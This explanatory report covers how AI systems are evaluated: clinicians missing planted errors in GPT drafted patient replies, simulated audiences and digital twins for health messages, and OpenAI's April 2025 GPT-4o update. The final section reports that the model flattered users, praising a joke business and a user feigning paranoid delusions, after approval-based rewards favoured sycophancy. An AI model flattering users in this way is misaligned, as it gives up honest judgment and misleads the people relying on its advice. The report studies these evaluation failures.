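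Simulations and live pilots can give very different impressions of the same technology. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that, in a simulation with 100 invented cancer patients, radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of GPT-4's drafts fit to send without further editing. In one of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The specialties differed, and clinicians may ignore a draft without judging it unfit. Still, a hospital that relied on the simulation would have expected far more use than occurred in the pilot.

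The oncologists also judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and 0.6% could pose a risk of death. Only a few simulated studies had clinicians edit the drafts. None of the live studies in the review reports measuring what share of faulty drafts clinicians sent to patients.

### Use, edits and time in live systems

Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians during a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023. On average, clinicians used 20% of the available drafts. In primary care, pharmacists used 44%, while physicians and other prescribing clinicians used 15%. Replying took an average of 12 seconds longer than before the pilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

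Clinicians nevertheless reported less strain. Their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their exhaustion also declined. Only 73 completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group. Since most replies did not start from a draft, other causes may have contributed to such a large drop.

Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 physicians to get access to drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues without access. They estimated that drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, with no significant change in writing time. In the group with immediate access, median reading time rose by five seconds, from 26 to 31. Most people would need more than five seconds to read one of the drafts in the paper, which has 103 words. Physicians may have finished reading after they clicked "start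 with draft", or may have skipped many drafts.

Later publications cover other hospitals but not newer models. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen in the spring of 2024. Physicians started from the draft for 58% of replies but usually discarded nearly all of its text. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of the draft. Total time was almost the same for replies started from the draft and those started blank, at 153 and 157 seconds.

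*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health workers at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and patients got replies 6.76% sooner. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to read. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, across 35 studies published up to September 2025, that use was low in live pilots, time savings were inconsistent, and drafts nearly always needed editing.

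### Physicians who missed planted errors

Biro and colleagues measured how many errors clinicians miss in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports the results. The researchers asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

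- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

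Physicians can also edit a draft without catching its errors. If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, at least four must have changed the text and left the error in. They may have improved the tone or added a detail without questioning the medical advice.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since only one had caught every error, at least 14 of those 15 had sent a message containing one. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the system was working well.

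The study is small. With 13 of 20 physicians missing that error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The four errors chosen for the study also can't represent every mistake a model makes. It is unclear from the reported figures how many of the physicians would have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply from scratch. This could be measured by adding a second group who reply without drafts.

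Research on medical images supports the suspicion that the draft itself is part of the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right in 82.3% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Rating a mammogram is a simpler decision than replying to a patient, but both require a clinician to disagree with an answer already on the screen when it is wrong.

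### Why rating the drafts is not enough

The usual way to compare drafting systems is to have clinicians score their output. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages. They scored two hospital-managed systems higher than Epic's and thought those systems' drafts would need less editing. Such ratings help a hospital choose a system, but they don't show whether a clinician trying to get through a full inbox would notice a draft's faults, because raters are looking for them.

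Better drafts may also make clinicians less careful. Biro and colleagues suggest that their participants' attention declined because most of the drafts were sound, and they note that complacency grows with a system's reliability. As a hypothetical example, suppose one system makes errors in 10% of its drafts and clinicians miss 30% of those errors, so errors reach patients in 3% of the replies that start from a draft. A better system makes errors in only 5% of its drafts, but clinicians trust it more and miss 65% of them, so errors reach patients in 3.25% of those replies. Every rating of the drafts would favour the second system, although its patients would be slightly worse off. Nobody has shown how quickly attention declines in a real inbox.

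Automated measures of editing have the same limitation. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compare a model's draft with a reply that a clinician wrote. A second model matches the two texts sentence by sentence. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combine them as

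F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

They tested three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Without special training or instructions, the models drafted replies to 300 real messages with an average precision of 0.07 and recall of 0.26. To turn a draft into the clinician's own reply, someone would have had to delete 93% of it and write 74% of the final text.

The method estimates how much editing a draft needs to match a clinician's own answer. This is a strict test, since two good clinicians may answer the same patient differently. When the researchers compared only the themes of the replies, such as test results or follow-up appointments, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.58. The models were especially weak at asking patients for more information. Clinicians who see the draft before writing their own answer may edit it much less than the method estimates.

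Researchers can plant errors in AI drafts and check whether clinicians correct them before the replies go out. They should count corrected errors rather than edited drafts, because a physician may have changed only the greeting. The test also needs sound drafts. Otherwise, a clinician who distrusted and rewrote everything would get a perfect score, and the hospital would not notice that the tool was saving no work.

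### Whether a mock inbox exaggerates carelessness

An obvious objection to such a test is that wrong advice could not make a child sicker or lead to a complaint against the physician. The participants also didn't know the patients. A family doctor who remembered that a child had diabetes might have recognised the danger at once.

However, people who know they are being studied may be more careful than usual and may have fewer interruptions. Hu and colleagues describe inbox work that often continues after regular hours, when a tired clinician may read less closely than a study volunteer.

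Several participants edited a draft but left the error in, which is slight evidence that indifference doesn't fully explain the missed errors. If participants had simply clicked through the task, most of those who missed an error would have sent the draft unchanged. The frequency of errors in the study could make it understate or overstate how often clinicians miss them in practice. Finding one of the four errors should have made a physician more suspicious of the remaining drafts, and real errors may be rarer and so easier to miss. But if real drafts are wrong more often, clinicians may learn to distrust them.

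The mock inbox also differs from live use because the participants' task was to review and edit drafts, while clinicians in most live pilots ignored most of theirs. The miss rate is therefore more relevant to replies that start from a draft, and can't be applied to every message a hospital receives. Even for replies that start from a draft, the rate may differ because clinicians may avoid drafts that look wrong.

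A hospital could test the objection by putting invented patients into the live inbox. Staff would agree in advance but would not know which messages were tests, and the software would hold back replies to the test messages. Clinicians would work under normal pressure and believe a real person might be waiting. A trial outside the live system should come first, because connecting an untested tool to live records carries risks. For this reason, *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated mock portal for early tests. At Groningen, six physicians tried the drafting tool in a dummy environment for three months before their colleagues used it.

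### What a review of sent replies can add

A review after release can use real messages, drafts and replies. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 complete sets of the three at Stanford, from October 2024 to January 2025. A physician read 100 of the drafts with the patients' records and found errors in 57, nearly all involving clinical reasoning.

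The 57% figure can't be applied to all drafts because the researchers deliberately included many that an automatic checker had flagged. The basic version of the checker flagged 43% of the 100 drafts in the sample, compared with 22% of the 1,570 drafts from which the sample came. The list of errors was also broad and included breaches of the clinic's usual procedures.

The researchers tried to improve the checker by showing it up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them. It then identified 64% of the broad error types the physician had found, up from 58%. About 40% of the types it reported were wrong. A checker like this can help reviewers choose which replies to read first, but it is too inaccurate to count errors by itself.

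A hospital could also use records of this kind to estimate how often clinicians miss errors in real work. It would draw a random sample of replies that started from a draft. One doctor would look for errors in the drafts without seeing what the clinician sent, and another would check whether each error was still in the reply. This method avoids the artificial setting of a simulation but takes far more reading. If 5% of drafts contained a serious error, 1,000 drafts would yield only about 50 such drafts, and an estimated miss rate of 65% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Biro and colleagues got 80 observations from 20 physicians because they knew in advance which drafts were faulty.

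Reports of harm are useful for finding individual failures but are a poor measure of how common they are. A parent whose child ends up in hospital may never learn that the reply missed the warning signs, and the hospital's staff may not connect the admission to the reply. Reviewers could look for such cases by reading the replies sent to patients who needed emergency care in the following days, though this too could reveal only the causes of errors and not how often they occur.

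### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Hospitals can easily measure how much clinicians change the drafts, but a low edit rate doesn't by itself show that the drafts are good. Clinicians may also leave a draft alone because they haven't checked it properly. Two hypothetical clinics, each with 1,000 replies that started from a draft, show how results can differ widely at the same edit rate.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
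|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 10 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 9 | 30 |
| Drafts edited for other reasons | 191 | 170 |
| Edit rate | 20% | 20% |
| Replies sent with an error | 1 | 70 |

The size of a clinician's edit doesn't show how clinically important it is. Correcting a medicine's name in a 50-word draft changes 2% of the words but could prevent serious harm. Adding a new greeting and closing line changes much more of the text without affecting the advice.

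In the Groningen study, replies that kept a meaningful part of the draft typically contained 86% of its words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues see the pattern of use and editing as a sign of safe use. But they measured word overlap and time, and did not check the sent replies for errors. Their figures would be the same whether the drafts were excellent or busy physicians overlooked mistakes.

A high edit rate is hard to interpret too, because clinicians may be correcting dangerous advice or only changing a tone they dislike. The rate at which they use drafts is also ambiguous. In New York, changes to the prompts raised it from 12% to 20%. That is an improvement if the new drafts were more accurate, but if they only sounded better, more errors may have reached patients.

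To interpret its edit rate, a hospital needs to see how clinicians handle some drafts with planted errors and others it knows are sound. If they correct nearly all the errors and leave most of the sound drafts unchanged, a low edit rate in live use suggests that most of the AI's drafts are sound. If they send faulty and sound drafts unedited equally often, the hospital can't count their approval as a safety check.

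## Campaign messages tested on simulated audiences

Staff can check the facts in a campaign text, as clinicians do with drafted replies, but they can't learn from this how thousands of readers will react. They have traditionally had to ask a sample of people. Some researchers and companies now ask a language model to answer in the readers' place.

### The folic acid message engine

In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health Message Generation*, Schmälzle and Wilcox (2022) built an early system for writing campaign messages about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent serious birth defects if women take it early in pregnancy. They downloaded 25,304 tweets with the hashtag #folicacid and removed duplicates, advertisements and tweets in other languages. They trained GPT-2, a small forerunner of today's language models, on the remaining 11,311 tweets. The trained model wrote 1,000 new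 tweets within minutes.

An editor read a random sample of 60 tweets and kept 30, rejecting those that copied the training data, contradicted official health guidance or gave problematic advice. The system's mistakes included a tweet about drinking "4 breads" of folic acid a day and another that recommended four pounds, about 4.5 million times the official recommendation of 400 micrograms.

Next, 129 students rated the 30 AI tweets and 30 human ones without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, the AI tweets averaged 3.58 for clarity and 3.57 for quality, compared with 3.34 and 3.30 for the human tweets. The AI had an advantage because an editor had selected its tweets, while the human ones were a random sample from Twitter. Schmälzle and Wilcox therefore don't conclude that the AI writes better messages. A follow-up, *Artificial intelligence for health message generation* (2023),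 used a harder test, comparing AI messages with the most retweeted human ones.

Individual tweets differed from each other more than the two groups did, so a campaign can gain more by choosing the right tweet than by choosing who writes it. But choosing takes many ratings, because a message's average becomes stable only after about 25 to 30 people have rated it, according to Schmälzle and Wilcox. Each student rated 60 tweets in about 20 minutes, so rating all 1,000 that many times would have taken more than 400 students.

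### How a simulated audience works

A simulated audience is a language model that answers the same survey question many times, each time as a different reader. The simulated users who test chatbots hold a conversation, but a simulated reader sees one text and gives one answer. A comparison of two messages has four steps:

1. **Describe the readers.** The tester writes several hundred profiles with details such as age, education, region and political views, in roughly the same proportions as among the intended readers.
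2. **Show a message.** The model receives one profile, one message and a question, for example how likely this person is to take folic acid, from 0 to 100.
3. **Repeat.** The model answers for every profile and every message, in separate runs.
4. **Compare the averages.** The estimated advantage of message B is the average answer after B minus the average answer after A.

The tester should also include runs without any message, because B may beat A even if neither does any good. According to slides from the National Academies, models' answers shift with the wording of a question and the order of the options, so it is worth varying both.

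### A right ranking with the wrong effect size

Suppose a health agency wants to write to 100,000 women about folic acid. Message A is a text message. Message B adds a printed leaflet and costs £40,000 more. The agency tests both on a simulated audience and counts how many readers intend to take the vitamin. The second column shows how the real women would respond.

| | Simulated audience | Real readers |
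|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | 40% |
| Message A | 44% | 42% |
| Message B | 50% | 45% |
| B's lead over A | 6 points | 3 points |

The simulation ranks the messages correctly but could still lead to the wrong decision. It predicts that B would persuade 6,000 more women than A, at £6.67 each. In reality, B would persuade 3,000 more, at £13.33 each. If the agency could persuade women in some other way for £10 each, it should send A and spend the £40,000 saved on the other method.

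The error would also make a follow-up trial too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point lead, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency would need about 1,080 people per message. For a 3-point lead, it would need about 4,280. If it relied on the simulation and recruited 1,080 per message, it would have only about a 29% chance of confirming that B is better.

A high correlation between simulated and real effects doesn't rule out this problem. Here, the simulated effects of A and B are 4 and 10 points, twice the real effects of 2 and 5. If a hundred messages followed the same pattern, the correlation would be 1. The agency could halve the simulated effects, but it would first have to learn from tests with people that they were doubled.

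### Predicting the results of survey experiments

The best-known evidence for simulated audiences is a 2024 paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It covers 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants, representative of the American population. The experiments measured 476 effects of texts or other treatments on people's answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did.

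The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Predicted and actual effects were still strongly correlated, but the simulation systematically overestimated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones. He also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

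Part of the high correlation may come from the variety of the cases, as with OpenAI's failure forecasts. It is easier to predict which of two different kinds of treatment works better than to choose between two similar texts about folic acid. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments and so more closely resemble a campaign's choice. The correlations across the megastudies' 606 effects were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

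The size of the overestimate also depends on the model. In *LLMs in the Lab*, simulations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all reproduced the direction of the human effects, but Gemini consistently exaggerated them and Perplexity came closest to their real size. An agency that has worked out a correction for one model therefore has to recheck that correction when switching to another.

Field experiments measure people's behaviour rather than their survey answers. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested whether a model could predict the outcomes of published field experiments in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. *The AI interviewer* gives the accuracy as about 78% over 276 experiments. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, accuracy was lower for studies on gender or outside Western countries, so predictions may be less reliable for a campaign about pregnancy or one in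 a country such as Kenya.

Developers can improve the predictions by training a model on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies the model had not seen, its answers came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

### Digital twins of individual readers

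A campaign that sends different messages to different people has to predict how each person will react. Some companies sell digital twins for this purpose. A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about one real person and answers in that person's place.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building such twins, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. In the first test, the twins predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Olivier Toubia, then invited the same people to 19 new studies and asked their twins the same questions. The researchers compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

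For each answer, they calculated

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's and twins' answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

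| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins reached an accuracy of 0.748, but random numbers reach 0.629. Full twins, built from 500 answers that took people almost two and a half hours to give, were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, though they did improve the correlation with people's real answers. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues imagine two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both pairs are wrong by one point on average, but only the full twins put the two people in the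 right order.

The correlation of about 0.20 is compatible with the 0.85 for survey experiments. Hewitt and colleagues compared average effects across many experiments, and averaging largely cancels out individual quirks. Peng and colleagues compared people answering the same question, so the twin had to predict those quirks. A simulated audience may therefore be good enough for choosing one message for everyone but a poor guide to which reader should get which message.

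Newer models helped little. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the best correlation in any setting was 0.232. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, likewise found that a low average error does not prove that a model can predict individuals, because many models stay close to the answers people in general would give.

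Peng and colleagues also found that, for a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations from the people's average, about the error one would expect from asking only ten people. By the same calculation, a pretest with 30 people would have less than a third of the twins' squared error. The twins may do better than this suggests when comparing two messages, since an error that raises both averages equally doesn't affect the difference. But the twins' correlation with people was lower when participants saw different versions of a question, as they would in a message test.

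### Tests on health messages

In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tested messages about quitting smoking. Each of 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 had rated 10 of 124 messages. The model received each smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, and had to predict the other three.

The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Models that were not given a person's earlier ratings did so at most 39% of the time. When the researchers counted only whether a rating was positive, neutral or negative, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time. Most ratings were neutral or favourable, which made them easier to guess. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was no higher than 0.30 for the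 best models.

The twins were more useful for choosing messages. On average, smokers had rated the models' top-ranked messages higher than messages picked at random. The smokers' own top-rated messages scored higher still, by less than half a point. This gap may exaggerate the models' weakness, because the researchers used the smokers' ratings both to pick those messages and to score them. But the ratings measure how helpful a message seems, and Han and colleagues caution that this may not fully capture whether people smoke less.

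Small models can do much worse. *PHORECAST* (Qadri, Nhu and colleagues, 2025) collected reactions to 37 public health posters from 1,095 Americans. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model predicted their exact ratings 16.8% of the time, compared with 16.5% for random guessing. When asked to write a participant's thoughts, it began with words like "I'm not sure" in 80% of cases. Training it on other participants' answers made exact matches 2.4 times as frequent.

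This training helped some groups more than others. For Gemma, another small model, the share of predictions within two points of the real rating rose slightly overall, from 66.9% to 68.0%, but it fell from 88.9% to 58.3% for non-binary participants and from 91.7% to 62.5% for agnostics. These two drops could be chance, since they are based on only 36 and 24 ratings, but the samples are also too small to establish that the trained model works for these groups.

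### Confusing wording and weak versions

A simulated audience is best at finding large faults. The agency can prompt a model to answer as a hundred different readers and ask what a message tells them to do. If the simulated readers give three different answers, the wording needs to be clearer. The agency can also discard a version that scores far below the others, since the survey experiments suggest that model predictions can often separate strong treatments from weak ones.

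A simulated result showing that the wording is clear is weaker evidence. Peng and colleagues found that twins often showed knowledge their human counterparts lacked, and that their reasoning was closer to textbook decision-making. A model playing someone who left school at 16 can still define a neural tube defect, so it may correctly interpret a leaflet that such a reader would not understand. The agency should ask a few people with little schooling to explain the leaflet in their own words.

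*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers aren't evidence of accuracy. A model could reproduce the spread of answers in a normal survey perfectly and still misjudge how much a message changes them. Only a comparison with a real experiment can show whether the model estimates that change accurately.

### Small groups that the average hides

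Suppose a folic acid message offends women who have lost a pregnancy, and they make up 2% of its readers. If the message lowers their willingness to take the vitamin by 40 points on the 100-point scale and doesn't change anyone else's, the average falls by only 0.8 points. The agency would hardly notice so small a change, even in a perfect simulation.

Real simulations add to the problem because their readers are too alike. In Peng and colleagues' studies, digital twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Models have particular trouble with interactions, where an effect depends on a second factor, such as when a message works for one group and backfires for another. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of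 the interactions when Cui and colleagues had it repeat 154 psychology experiments.

A small human pretest isn't enough by itself, because 30 randomly chosen readers have only a 45% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 2% of the audience. The agency should identify who might take the message badly, recruit several people from each such group, and read their comments separately from the average. It can use the simulation to suggest groups it had not considered, as long as it doesn't treat a calm simulated answer as permission to release the message.

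### Repetition and later events

Simulated readers normally see a message once, but a real campaign may send it every week. Repetition can help readers remember the advice, but it can also annoy them. A tester could tell the model that the reader has already seen the message five times, but the validation studies described here give no reason to trust the answer. The agency would learn more from a panel of people who receive the messages over several weeks.

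A test can also become outdated. If newspapers report a contaminated batch of vitamins the day after the test, readers may react differently to the message. Bickley warns that simulated respondents are especially questionable for fast-moving events, because the model's knowledge comes from its training data. Adding the news to the prompt supplies the facts but not how people feel about them. It is safer to repeat a short test with real people just before sending, and to be ready to stop the campaign.

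### Experiments in the training data

A model may predict a published experiment correctly because its training data included the results, in which case its score would be weak evidence that it can predict the effects of new messages. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high, so memorized results can't explain most of their finding.

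Published results in a model's training data can still distort individual tests. Peng and colleagues studied the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Their digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. A company that sells simulated audiences could therefore make its product look good by demonstrating it on famous studies. A buyer can guard against this by asking for results on experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, or by having the product predict the results of a few of the buyer's own past campaigns that were never made public.

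### A human pretest of the finalists

The agency can use the simulation to shorten a long list of messages and leave the final choice to people. After an editor has removed messages with false claims from a list of 1,000, the model might rank the rest, and people would rate only the top ten. At 30 ratings per message, this takes 300 ratings instead of up to 30,000.

Thirty ratings per message are enough to identify a poor finalist but not to tell two good ones apart. If different people rate each message and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the agency has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. It would need about 250 people per message to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points. If two finalists are that close and cost the same, either may be a sensible choice.

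Simulated answers can also support a larger human trial. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways of adding predictions to an experiment without letting the model's errors bias the result. In the simplest version, the model predicts the answers of everyone in the trial and of many more profiles, and the researchers calculate

corrected average = average prediction for all profiles + average of (real answer − prediction) among the participants

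If the model predicts that 50% of readers will take the vitamin after message B, but its predictions for the actual participants are 5 points too high, the corrected figure is 45%. The predictions can also make the estimate more precise, but the gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With the best weighting, the agency can reduce the number of participants it needs by at most about r², where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. At the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, the reduction is 4%, or 40 people in a trial of 1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 25%, or 250 people.

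None of these tests shows what people do after reading a message. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI used for real time selection of actionable messages* describes a project that went further than most. Researchers used an AI tool to select HIV-prevention messages, and men who have sex with men rated these as more relevant and effective than other messages. In a field experiment covering 42 US counties, health agencies with access to the selection process posted more such messages. This shows that agencies found the tool useful, but not that readers changed their behaviour. An agency could measure behaviour by A/B testing two finalists on a small part of its list and counting how many people order the vitamin.

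## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Days after the full release, OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and published few details. Users soon began posting screenshots of excessive praise. VentureBeat (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT said a joke business selling excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another case, the model praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

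By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May described the release process in detail. Outsiders can't check most of that account, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

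### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they want to put their £20,000 savings into a café that serves only cold toast, and asks for its opinion. ChatGPT could call the idea brilliant and tell them to trust their instincts, or it could say that few people would pay for cold toast and suggest a weekend market stall before they risk any savings. Both replies can be friendly, but the first is sycophantic because it gives up honest judgment to please the user.

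Some researchers define sycophancy more broadly than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) limits it to endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. A tester can measure this by asking a factual question with and without the user's wrong opinion and comparing the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also includes excessive emotional validation and any other pursuit of approval at the expense of truth or safety. The April problem fits this broader definition. OpenAI reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A test made only of factual questions could have missed much of that.

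### Four checks before the release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update. The checks they applied fall into four groups.

**Offline evaluations** run a candidate model on fixed sets of questions and score its mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those for behaviour. But none of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

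Experienced OpenAI staff test each candidate model before release by talking to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". They judge it partly by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Some of them said the April candidate felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

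**Safety evaluations** could block a release if the model did badly. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. It ran two other kinds of test only for especially capable models or risky new products: tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and organised attempts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI hasn't published the update's safety scores, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that only the candidates with the highest intelligence and safety scores reached the A/B test. Someone who wants encouragement for a bad business plan isn't malicious, and praising the plan breaks no rule on prohibited content.

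In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and their usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' subjective doubts justified holding back a version with good scores. It says it released the update because users in the A/B tests reacted positively, and it now calls that decision wrong.

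### How the reward signals may have caused it

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

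An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the frank reply about the café scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w, the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user approval

| Weight of user approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Frank |
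| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 | Frank |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The ranking reverses once the weight passes one third. If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, either change alone raises it to only 30%, but together they raise it to 40% and reverse the ranking. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that its changes had looked beneficial individually and may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately can miss this effect, so engineers also need to test the finished model.

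The explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and has not published the weights or an experiment that removes the new signal. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Why users' approval is a poor safeguard

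The A/B test counted the same kind of thumbs-up that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. If users give more approval to flattering replies, training makes the model more flattering, and the extra approval then counts as an improvement in the test. Testing more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

There is experimental evidence that people rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average than that of non-sycophantic ones. The difference was the same in a study with hypothetical situations and one in which people talked to the model. A rating in a study differs somewhat from a click in ChatGPT, but both record a reaction before the person has lived with the consequences of the advice. The café's owner, for example,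 may give the flattering reply a thumbs-up months before running out of money.

The returns chatbot could fail in the same way. A customer whose leaking kettle is 34 days old will probably be happier with a chatbot that promises a refund the rules forbid than with one that offers only a replacement. If the shop counts thumbs-up ratings, the chatbot that breaks the rules may score higher. Counting how many customers use the chatbot again doesn't solve this, because people may also come back for praise or promises.

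The A/B test users could approve of the update on average even though other people complained publicly. An average can rise even if a minority strongly dislikes the new version, and someone choosing between two answers sees little of a habit that becomes tiresome over a weekend of use. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said while answering questions on Reddit after the rollback that some users did like the version's outgoing style.

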